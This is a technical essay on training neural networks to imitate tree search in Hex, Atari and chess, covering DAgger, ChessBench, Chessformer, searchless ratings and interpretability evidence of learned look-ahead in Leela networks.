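|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates between A and B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.001 |
| Hesitates between A and C | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1.44 |

Playing B would probably do almost no harm, while playing C would probably be a blunder. The chosen-move loss is the same for both networks, but the visit-count loss is far higher for the one that might play C.

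The visit-count loss works because visits reflect how good a move looks. In a position with two moves, and ignoring RAVE, the formula that the search uses to divide its simulations gives about 1,700 of the 10,000 visits to a move that wins one percentage point less often than the better one. A move that wins five points less often gets about 170. A network of limited size has to make mistakes somewhere, and this loss pushes them towards positions where they do little harm.

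The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well. Anthony and colleagues report "prediction errors" of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-count network, but these are probably match rates. The errors they give for the network's top three moves are larger than those for its top move, which is impossible because a move outside the top three cannot be the top move. In a May 2017 draft, they also called the chosen-move network the slightly better predictor, with 52.2% against 50.0%, which makes sense only if higher is better. On either reading, each network predicted the search's move in about half of the positions.

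Even so, the visit-count network was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which means scoring about 57% against the other. The margin was much larger in the May draft, where the visit-count network won 93% of the games. The NIPS reviews of *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) suggest one possible reason for the change. A reviewer asked whether the networks in another of the draft's matches had played their most probable moves or drawn moves at random from their probabilities. Random draws favour the network with sharper probabilities, and two training methods may differ in that. If the draft's match used random draws, part of the 93% was unrelated to which network had the better first choice.

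### Positions the teacher never showed

Both networks learned from positions that a search had reached, not from positions that their own moves lead to. Kakade and Langford described this mismatch, usually called distribution shift.

The errors can compound. Suppose a learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the positions the expert reaches, and a game takes *T* moves. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular move is at most ε. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining move wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or about ε*T*²/2. With an error rate of 1% and 40 moves, that is up to about 8 mistakes, compared with 0.4 for a learner that always recovered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound as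 *T*²ε and note that some problems reach that rate of growth.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on positions from the expert's own play.
2. Let the learner play, and record the positions it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those positions.
4. Add the answers to the old data, retrain the learner on everything, and return to step 2.

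The expert now chooses only the answers, not the positions, so the learner gets corrections where it goes wrong. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra loss then grows as *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. An expert can steer back when a learner driver drifts towards the kerb, so *u* is small in that case, but it can be large in Hex because a player who loses a winning position may never get it back.

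Anthony and colleagues followed this procedure with the visit-count network. In each of three rounds, the search analysed 100,000 new positions from the network's own games. The final network was 120 Elo points stronger than the first.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from the source of the positions, because the training set also quadrupled in size. The theory has also become less settled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary imitation trained with the logarithmic loss can do as well as interactive methods such as DAgger for the same number of expert games. Their proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly, and they still expect interactive methods to help in practice. In response, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts single answers from the expert instead of whole games, and proves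 that interactive training then needs less data, provided that the expert can recover from mistakes without losing much. Single answers are the natural measure for the Hex experiment, which used one position from each game, but it is doubtful that the expert could recover so easily.

Developers of language models now use similar methods to distil a large model into a small one. The small model writes a text, and the large one gives probabilities for what should come next at each point. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) names DAgger as the earlier answer to the same problem. According to *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), one standard form of this training is DAgger's retraining step with the teacher's full distribution as the target. Training on the teacher's single choice is then a special case, as training on the chosen move is in Hex.

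### Equal strength without equal moves

The final network then played its teacher and won 87 of 162 games, or 54%. Because Hex strongly favours the first player, the two played one game from each side for each of the 81 possible opening moves.

If the games were independent, the result is consistent with the network being anywhere from about 30 Elo points weaker to about 80 points stronger. The format also hides differences in strength, because many openings nearly decide the game, and in those each player wins once regardless of which is better. So the match shows only rough equality between one evaluation and 10,000 simulations.

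The match rates of about one half are for the networks trained on the first 100,000 positions. The final network probably matched the search more often, but it is very unlikely to have matched it nearly every time. The search uses random playouts, so even the search may choose a different move when it analyses a close position a second time.

The guarantees for imitation don't explain the result. A player makes up to about 40 moves in a game, so a network that differs on half of them differs about 20 times. If each difference could lose the whole game, adding up the worst cases would give a bound of 20 games lost per game played, which is too loose to be useful. Kakade and Langford's formula explains the result better because it weights each difference by its actual effect on the expected score. The network scored 54% against the search, which would score 50% against itself, so the gains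 and losses from these differences roughly cancelled out.

The match result doesn't show how the network's departures from the search's moves cancelled out. Most may have replaced one move with another of equal value. The network may also have lost ground in some positions and gained it in others. This is plausible because the search starts from scratch in each position and relies on random games, whereas the network has learned from 400,000 analyses and may average out some of the noise.

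### The same method on Atari games

An earlier attempt to copy a search was less successful. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to play seven Atari video games and trained networks to predict its actions. They collected 800 plays of each video game, which Anthony and colleagues put at 800,000 moves. The search took seconds to choose an action, while a network took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

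One network learned only from games the search played. The other learned partly from games it played itself, with the search supplying the right action at each step, which is a form of DAgger. Both had the same amount of data. The table gives average scores, with every player making a random move 5% of the time.

| Game | Search | Network taught on the search's games | Network taught partly on its own games |
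|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 5,342 | 5,388 |
| Breakout | 406 | 175 | 215 |
| Enduro | 788 | 558 | 601 |
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 18,850 | 11,574 | 13,189 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,273 | 2,701 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 672 | 670 |

This is the controlled test that the Hex experiment lacks. Letting the network choose the positions raised its score by 8% to 23% in four games and made little difference in the other three. The network still scored well below the search in most of the games, and reached 28% of the search's score in Space Invaders.

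Anthony and colleagues credit their training method for doing better, and the visit-count target may well have helped, since the Atari networks in the table learned only the chosen action. But information about how much worse the other actions were did not always help. Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict the search's value estimate for every action, and in four of the seven titles it scored lower than the network trained on the search's games.

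The tasks also differ in whether the network has the same information as the search, which affects how well it can copy the search. In Hex, both see the same board. In Atari, the search reads the emulator's internal state and can try out the real future of the game, while the network sees only the last four screens. No amount of training would let the network predict the right action when it depends on something those screens don't show.

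A network that successfully imitates a search also copies the search's faults. In Seaquest, a submarine can earn a large reward by collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes longer than the search looks ahead, so the search doesn't try to rescue divers, and neither does the network that learned from it.

### The network inside the search

Anthony and colleagues then gave the trained network to the search it had imitated. When the search compares moves, it now adds a bonus to each move's score:

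100 · *p*(*a*) / (*n*(*a*) + 1)

Here *n*(*a*) is the number of visits to the move. For a move with probability 0.5, the bonus falls from 50 at the start to 0.05 after 999 visits, so the network mainly determines which moves the search tries first, as in AlphaGo Zero.

With 10,000 simulations each, the search with the network won 97% of its games against the plain search, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Doubling the plain search's simulations won it only 56%, or about 40 points. If every further doubling added as much, the plain search would need more than 100 million simulations a move to catch up. (The May draft gives 115 points for a doubling, which would bring the figure down to about 400,000.)

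One of the conference's reviewers objected that evaluating a network slows each simulation, so a fair match would give both players equal time. The result for doubling suggests that this makes little difference. If the network halved the speed of the search, equal time would give the plain search twice as many simulations, which is worth about 40 to 115 points out of 600.

Adding a network that was only about as strong as the search made the search far stronger. The two have different strengths, since the network applies what it learned from other positions and the search checks what happens in the current one. The network then no longer matched the best available player, which was now the search that used it. Anthony and colleagues use the term expert iteration for repeating this cycle of training the network on the search and adding it to the search, as AlphaGo Zero does.

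The size of the improvement also shows how weak the original teacher was. After further rounds, the program won 59% of 162 games against MoHex, an established Hex program, which was running ten times as many simulations but without the endgame solver it uses in tournaments. According to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), MoHex can play perfectly on boards of up to 9×9, and an AlphaZero-style program can learn to play almost perfectly on a 9×9 board in about three hours on one graphics card. Vinge's Principle makes an exception for games where perfect play is within reach, and 9×9 Hex has turned out to be one. But the exception doesn't explain the tie in 2017, because the teacher lost 97% of its games to an improved version of itself and so was far from perfect.

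Later networks on the same board remained weaker than a search that used them. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) measured how much a tree search of 800 simulations added to the strength of several Hex networks. The search added 462 points to a network trained on data from the 2017 project. To one trained by a variant of expert iteration, it added 481 points early in training, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. The smallest gain on the 9×9 board was 123 points, for a network trained in the manner of AlphaZero. A network trained the same way on a 13×13 board gained 269. The matches played every opening from both sides, which makes the gaps look smaller than they would in ordinary play.

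## Chess networks that play without search

The Hex network matched its teacher, but the teacher was weak and the board was small. Chess is a harder test, because nobody can compute perfect play from the opening position and the best engines are far stronger than any human. Researchers have also rated several chess networks with and without search on the same scale, which makes the gap between the two easier to measure than in Go.

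### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to distil Stockfish into a network. They took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, removed duplicates, and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each remaining position. The resulting public dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion evaluations. Almost every new game soon reaches positions that aren't in the dataset, so a network could not play well by memorising it.

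Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted this number, *c*, into a chance of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368*c*))

A one-pawn advantage becomes 59%, and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%. Every forced checkmate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes.

They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters on three different targets:

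- A network trained on action values receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the win percentage that Stockfish gave that move. To play, it runs once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.
- A network trained on state values receives only a position and predicts the win percentage of the player to move. To play, it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
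- A network trained on copied moves predicts which move Stockfish rated highest. To play, it runs once and picks the most probable move.

Predicting values limits the harm that a wrong prediction can do. Let *Q*(*a*) be Stockfish's win percentage for the move *a* and *q*(*a*) the network's prediction of it, and suppose that no prediction is off by more than ε. If Stockfish prefers *a*\* and the network prefers *b*, then *q*(*b*) is at least *q*(*a*\*), and therefore

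*Q*(*b*) ≥ *q*(*b*) − ε ≥ *q*(*a*\*) − ε ≥ *Q*(*a*\*) − 2ε

If the network predicts Stockfish's evaluation of every move to within half a percentage point, the move it picks is at most one percentage point worse than Stockfish's by that evaluation. A network trained only to predict the top-ranked move, like the chosen-move network in Hex, has no such guarantee.

### The students and their teachers in one tournament

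Ruoss and colleagues played 400 games between every pair of players. The players included Leela Chess Zero and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which succeeded AlphaGo Zero and learned chess as well as Go. Each of these two programs played in three versions, one with a search of 400 simulations and two without search.

| | One evaluation of the position | One evaluation per legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
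| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest ChessBench network | – | 2299 | 2711 (its teacher, Stockfish) |

The ChessBench network is 412 points weaker than its teacher, so it should score about 8.5% against the teacher. AlphaZero's policy network should score about 2% against AlphaZero with search, and Leela's about 4% against Leela with search. These gaps are much smaller than the 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero and its network, but the chess searches were short, and chess ratings are more compressed because a much weaker player can still get a draw.

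The formula from Kakade and Langford converts the gap into an average loss per move. The teacher would score 50% against itself and the network scores 8.5%, so the network's departures from the teacher lower its score by about 41 percentage points per game. Over 40 moves, that averages about one point per move. The loss is probably not spread evenly. Master-strength players who reviewed the network's games for Ruoss and colleagues found that in most of its defeats by other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

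Increasing the network's size helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised the rating from 2025 to 2259, and then doubling the size added only 40 points.

The teacher was also a weakened version of Stockfish. It spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Its rating was 2711 under this constraint and 2935 when it could divide the 1.5 seconds freely among the moves.

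Even without search, the largest ChessBench network needed about 57 milliseconds per move on one TPU, because it evaluates every legal move separately. Leela with a search of 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and was 559 points stronger. Leela's policy network took about 4 milliseconds and was as strong as the ChessBench network.

The ChessBench networks also play worse in unfamiliar positions. Fischer random chess keeps the usual rules for moving but shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces. The 9-million-parameter network had a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary blitz games but only 1539 in this variant. The two ratings come from different pools, so the size of the drop is approximate, but Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their networks could not handle the unfamiliar positions.

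### What the match rate leaves out

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three targets by training networks of 9 million parameters on a million games. The match rates show how often each network chose Stockfish's best move. Each Lichess puzzle has one clearly winning line, and the network has to find every move in that line. The last two columns give Elo ratings relative to the network trained to copy moves.

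| Target | Match rate | Puzzles solved | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Copied moves | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The network trained on state values chose Stockfish's move less than two percentage points more often than the network trained to copy moves, but it was 257 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 81% against it. In Hex, training on visit counts had a similar advantage over training on the chosen move. Action values did better than state values mostly because they provided more data, since a position has about 30 legal moves and each one gives a training example. With 40 million examples each, the two did equally well.

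Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the copied moves contain less information, and that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves would close most of the gap. The two value networks also run about 30 times per move, while the copying network runs once. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, count playing with a value network this way as a search of depth one. The extra evaluations probably explain part of the 257-point gap. Leela's value network, for example, was 126 points stronger than its policy network.

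A stronger teacher did not help a network of this size. When Stockfish had 0.5 seconds per move instead of 0.05, the match rate rose from 62.2% to 63.0%, but the share of puzzles solved fell from 84.0% to 83.3%. The network's own limits, not its teacher's quality, seem to have determined how well it played.

Adding layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed helped only up to a point. Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the previous one, so a deeper network could in principle carry out more steps of something like a search. The match rate was 60.7% for 8 layers, 61.6% for 16 and 61.2% for 32, and the puzzle scores followed the same pattern. The test is limited because deeper networks must have narrower layers to stay the same size. The results are also noisy, since a network with 4 layers did much worse than one with 2.

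Ye and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next four half-moves Stockfish would play and the positions between them, building up this continuation over 20 passes. After training on 100,000 games, it matched Stockfish's move 48.7% of the time and had a rating of 1995. A network that learned only the next move from the same games reached 36.6% and 1467. The network with the higher match rate was also the stronger player, but Stockfish, rated 2689 in the same tournament, was still almost 700 points ahead of it. Adding a tree search of 100 simulations to the next-move network raised its rating by only 2 points, probably because the value network guiding the search was too poor for the search to help much.

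### Why 2895 against people is a different scale

Ruoss and colleagues also had their largest network play 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, where it earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. Its teacher, which beat it in the tournament, is rated 2711, but on a different scale, so the two ratings don't show that the network is stronger.

The teacher's 2711 comes from games against other programs. In 228 games on Lichess, nearly all of them against bots, the network's rating was 2299, and Ruoss and colleagues set the tournament scale so that the network is also rated 2299 there. People on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups have few opponents in common, and the Elo formula can't be used to compare a 2895 earned against people with a 2711 earned against programs.

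Ruoss and colleagues offer two further explanations. Bots punish tactical mistakes that a person in a fast game may overlook, and people resign lost positions while bots play on. Playing on matters because the network is bad at finishing won games. It gives a checkmate in three moves and one in five the same 100% chance of winning, so it may switch from one plan to another and never complete either. Stockfish, the network's teacher, would still win from the position after each of these moves, so none is a mistake by its standard. But the game is a draw if the same position occurs for the third time, and the network can't predict this because its input is only the current board.

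For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues therefore added two rules. A move that would produce a position for the third time is scored as a 50% chance of winning. When the network rates all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, Stockfish chooses among them. So the network played people without search except in positions where it was already winning.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings run well above those from tournaments between people, and nobody has tested the networks at slow time limits. The only recorded games outside the online pools are five that a Leela network won without search against a player rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Five straight wins are compatible with a winning chance as low as 55% per game.

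### Chessformer: one evaluation per move

The strongest searchless ratings since then come from networks that learned from Leela's search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how the squares relate in a given position. A diagonal, for instance, matters more when a bishop stands on it. The same design is used to predict human moves, but the version trained for playing strength has 191 million parameters and learned from games that Leela played against itself. In those games, an earlier network with 100 million parameters searched 600 nodes per move, and the new network was trained to predict how that search distributed its visits among the possible moves.

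Monroe and colleagues used nearly the same tournament setup as Ruoss and colleagues and fixed the largest ChessBench network at its previous rating of 2299. Chessformer reached 2374 ± 37 with one evaluation per move and 2466 ± 36 with one per legal move. The single-evaluation version needed about 56 times less arithmetic per move than the ChessBench network. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) had measured an earlier version, trained on searches of the same size, at 2347 ± 10 in 1,000 games against the ChessBench network.

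Among networks trained in the same way, the better predictor is usually the better player. Monroe and colleagues compared small networks that differed mainly in how they represented the board. The weakest design matched the search's move in 56.6% of positions. A second matched it in 57.5% and was 40 Elo points stronger than the weakest, and the final design matched it in 58.5% and was 83 points stronger than the weakest. Playing strength therefore rose by about 44 points for each percentage point. In comparison, two ChessBench networks with nearly equal match rates but different training targets were 257 points apart.

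### Why no network can match such a search every time

None of these match rates could reach 100%. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to chance in Leela's training games and to the many positions with several good moves. Programs of this kind add noise to their training searches and choose some moves at random, as AlphaGo Zero did and as Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes for a recent chess program. When two moves are equally good, this randomness decides which one the search prefers.

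Suppose that three moves are about equally good and that repeated searches would choose them 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The best possible predictor always names the first and is right 40% of the time. A second run of the search itself would do worse. It agrees with the first run when both happen to choose the same move, which has a probability of

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

So an exact copy of a random teacher is not the best predictor of its moves. The calculation also gives a range for the best possible match rate, which lies between *r* and √*r*, where *r* is how often two independent runs of the search agree. If two runs agreed in 80% of positions, the best rate would be between 80% and 89%. Without measuring *r*, it is hard to say how much of a small network's 41% miss rate is due to the network rather than to randomness in the search.

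Stockfish's output is less random, but a network still can't predict the ChessBench labels perfectly. Where several moves had the same evaluation, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily as the best. Stockfish also worked under a time limit and kept its stored results from one move to the next, so its evaluations depended slightly on the order of the moves.

Failing to predict such a move doesn't weaken a player, but copying the randomness can weaken it a lot. A network that drew its moves from its predicted probabilities would resemble RandomBlue, the hypothetical program that plays an observer's forecast of Deep Blue. Miłosz and colleagues tried this with a Chessformer network. The network was 361 points stronger when they sharpened its probabilities in nearly decided positions, so that it mostly played its first choice there, than when it drew from the unaltered probabilities.

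### Imitating a search and playing without one

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search, even well, is a poor proxy for playing well without one, for two reasons. First, the training positions come from games played with search, which creates the same distribution shift seen in Hex. Second, the network learns to predict the search's visit counts, which are only a noisy guide to the move that gives a player without search the best chance of winning.

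The search's best move can be the wrong one for a network that imitates it. Suppose a sacrifice wins if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, and loses otherwise, while a quiet alternative scores 75% for either player. If the search finds each difficult move 99% of the time and the network finds each one 90% of the time, the sacrifice scores 0.99⁵, or 95%, for the search and 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the network. The search should therefore sacrifice, but the network should play the quiet move. By Kakade and Langford's formula, the network loses 20 percentage points relative to the search by playing the quiet move, and 36 points over the next five moves by copying the sacrifice.

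Some of the network's failures are simpler, because the target is right and the network fails to reproduce it. Leela's networks sometimes find a winning move at an earlier stage of the computation and then reject it. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the search would put almost all of its visits on the winning move in those positions.

To correct the mismatches, Miłosz and colleagues trained the released Chessformer network further by having it play against itself without search. After each move, the network's value output estimated whether the player's chances had improved, and training raised or lowered that move's probability accordingly. A penalty discouraged the network from abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. Without any penalty, the network ended up putting 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of four half-moves from the starting position.

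After 2,000 updates on about two million positions, the best version was 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points stronger than the original. In a 1,000-game match against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Even this gain is probably a little overstated, because Miłosz and colleagues trained many versions, and the best of many results tends to be partly luck.

The gain may have been small because the mismatches did little harm, or because the method could not repair them. Miłosz and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Their versions mostly corrected near misses in puzzles. In 71% of the positions the original network got wrong, its second choice was the winning move. The method can only reward moves that the network sometimes tries, and neither of the two versions they examined learned to play the winning move in the 390 positions where the original network had given it a probability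 below 5%.

In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same original network for the same 2,000 updates, but on the solutions to Lichess puzzles. Its accuracy on 100,000 unseen puzzles rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, about three times the largest gain from self-play. On hard puzzles, rated at least 2400, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 68.0%. But the network's playing strength fell by 258 points, and it scored 22% in 1,000 games against the original network.

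The control learned from positions chosen by someone else instead of positions from its own games, so it suffers from an exaggerated form of distribution shift. Another plausible reason is that every puzzle contains a winning move. A network trained only on puzzles may learn to play as if there is always one, and make a speculative attack where a quiet defence is needed. Another version in the same study solved 83% of a smaller set of puzzles and lost 933 of its 1,000 games. ChessBench had already shown signs of this gap between solving puzzles and playing well. Its largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles and Leela's policy network solved 88.6%, though the two were almost equally strong.

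The network that best predicts a search is therefore not necessarily the strongest player without one, since a network can improve slightly by moving away from what it learned to predict. So far, training for searchless play has added at most about 17 points to a network that got the rest of its strength from imitation.

### What search still adds

A network that evaluates each position only once can miss forced checkmates. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Chessformer network on 20,000 positions for each length of mate up to four moves, and on 4,465 positions with a mate in exactly five. A position counted as solved only if the network's first choice kept the forced mate at every step.

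| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the network | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Estimated accuracy on the first move | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

Longer mates are harder partly because they require more correct moves in a row. The second row of figures removes that effect. The network solves 58.0% of mates in five. A correct first move leaves a mate in four, which it solves 77.2% of the time, so its accuracy on the first move is about 58.0/77.2, or 75%, assuming the positions it reaches are about as hard as the four-move puzzles. The first move itself therefore gets harder to find as the mate gets longer. A search that examined every continuation nine half-moves deep would find all of these mates.

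Braun's experiment shows how much search adds to one fixed network. The network has 6.3 million parameters and learned by playing against itself for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Braun rated it in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The ratings are on a different scale from ChessBench's, so only the differences between them matter here.

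| Simulations per move | None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,658 | 2,456 | 2,925 | 3,114 | 3,251 |

The first 100 simulations add about 800 points, and each tenfold increase after that adds less than the one before. The searches used to train the network ran 300 to 800 simulations, which by interpolation gives them a rating of roughly 2,700 to 2,900. The network is therefore about 1,000 to 1,200 points weaker than the search it learned to predict. Without search, it scored 44% against a Stockfish that examined 1,000 positions per move, so one evaluation by this small network is nearly as effective as 1,000 of Stockfish's quicker ones.

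Larger networks come closer to the strength of the searches they are trained to predict. On ChessBench's rating scale, the best rating for a single evaluation rose from 2292 for Leela's network in 2024 to 2374 for Chessformer. Leela is rated 2858 when it uses the older network and 400 simulations. Chessformer would score about 6% against that player with a single evaluation, and about 10% with one evaluation per legal move. Chessformer's teacher searched 600 nodes with a network of similar size to the older one, so it was probably at least as strong as the 2858-rated player.

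The gap does seem to be narrowing. Without search, Chessformer was 278 points stronger than an older convolutional Leela network of about the same size. When each network ran inside the full engine with equal thinking time, the advantage was only 105 to 112 points. Chessformer had already learned some of what the search would otherwise have had to find. Part of the drop must come from draws, though, because about half of the games between the two engines were drawn.

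## What a chess network computes in a single pass

Leela's networks learn to predict searches that evaluate hundreds of positions for each move, while the network evaluates only one. The network could make up the difference by looking ahead itself, working through some of the continuations that the search would explore. Or it could do no planning and instead recognise patterns, such as a square from which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and favour the moves that searches usually choose in such positions.

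Studies of human players suggest that chess skill depends more on recognition than on calculation. According to *Matilda* (2026), which describes a chess program with separate parts for the two abilities, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players. William Chase and Herbert Simon traced the masters' advantage to perception, which leads them to the right moves to consider. A network need not play the way people do, but researchers can inspect and alter its internal computations, which they cannot do with a human player.

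### Three experiments on one network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It learned from searches run with an earlier network. For each of the 64 squares, the network keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, and every layer updates these lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which let every square draw information from every other square through weighted links. At the end, the network calculates a move's score from just the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

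The researchers looked for look-ahead in positions where it seemed most likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those in which a tiny Leela network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of 10% or less, while the large network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be obvious, even to the tiny network. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed. Each player's turn counts as a move here, so the third move is the player's follow-up after the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook mates on h4.

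Jenner and colleagues used a method called activation patching. They first changed each puzzle slightly, for instance by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the tiny network's output hardly changed. They then ran the large network on the original position, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the changed position. If the winning move's probability fell, the network's choice depended on information stored at that square in that layer.

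The changed square matters most in early layers, and the landing square of the first move matters most in the last layers. In between, the landing square of the *third* move (h4 in the example) becomes unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the winning move's log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing those of the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

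The network has about 1.5 million attention links, each of which can be cut by setting its weight to zero. In 30% of the puzzles, the strongest link in a head labelled L12H12 runs from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. A planner would have to send information in this direction, because the rook's mate is the reason for giving up the knight. Cutting that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

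Other heads follow how one type of piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would do from its new square. To test this, they cut the links that carry information out of that square in the heads for the piece concerned. In 60% of the puzzles with longer winning lines, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces made little difference.

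The third method uses a probe, a small model that learns to read one particular fact from the activations. To find where the third move lands, the probe gives each square *y* a score

(*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*f*))

where *h*(*y*) is the list of activations on *y*, *f* is the landing square of the first move, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. The highest score is its prediction. Using the activations after layer 12, the probe found the landing square of the best move two turns ahead in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. A probe on a copy of the network with random parameters managed 15%, so most of the information came from the trained network and not from the probe. A probe alone can't establish that the network uses the information, but the other two experiments show that the output depends on it.

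The choice of puzzles limits what the 92% shows. The network had solved all of them, and the opponent's replies were practically forced, whereas an ordinary position often has no single third move to predict. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, usually because the opponent captures a piece that the player has just offered. Most of the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, while a search compares several.

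### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes are less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move, accuracy is low but still better than on a random network, and Cruz takes this to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

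The effects depend heavily on the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, especially if the line ends in checkmate. Another head matters more in lines without a checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has much influence. But the same arrangement of squares seems to activate the same mechanism whether it occurs at moves one to three or at moves three to five.

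Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good moves, which began different lines, a probability of about one half. Altering the landing square of one line's first move made the network favour the other line. Altering the landing square of its third move often had the same effect, which is consistent with the network comparing where the two lines lead.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin and colleagues found signs that BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, also handles candidate moves separately. They approximated its layers with many small components, a large share of which respond to something recognisable, such as an enemy knight or a square where the queen could give check. For each of the two moves the network rated most probable, they picked the 100 components with the most influence on that probability. The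 two sets shared an average of 7% of their combined components, and less than 2% when one move was much more probable than the other. This fits a network that assesses several moves in parallel, though part of the separation follows from the design, because each move's score depends on its own pair of squares.

Cruz leaves open whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A network that had learned "a sacrifice here opens a file for the rook" as one pattern would also store something important on the rook's future square. The skill depends on the type of puzzle, which suggests that some of it is pattern matching. But a pattern for a whole combination would not explain why the same mechanism appears at different depths, or why the network's choice of move gets worse when the heads can't follow a piece onwards from its future square. These two findings look like evidence of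 reusable steps in a calculation.

Networks that were not trained to imitate a search can develop something similar to Leela's look-ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goals. The network stores future pushes in particular parts of its activations and extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence suggesting that another Sokoban agent, which also learned without a planner, searches internally. So Leela's look-ahead need not be peculiar to copying a search. More likely, some positions are hard to play well without look-ahead, so a network has to learn it whether it is predicting a planner's good moves or choosing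 its own.

The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next and can keep extending a plan. Leela's network runs through its 15 layers once, so its squares can exchange information only 15 times, however difficult the position is. This limit probably helps explain why its accuracy falls as forced mates get longer. Even if the network followed two lines for seven moves each, it would cover about a dozen positions, a small fraction of those the search examines.

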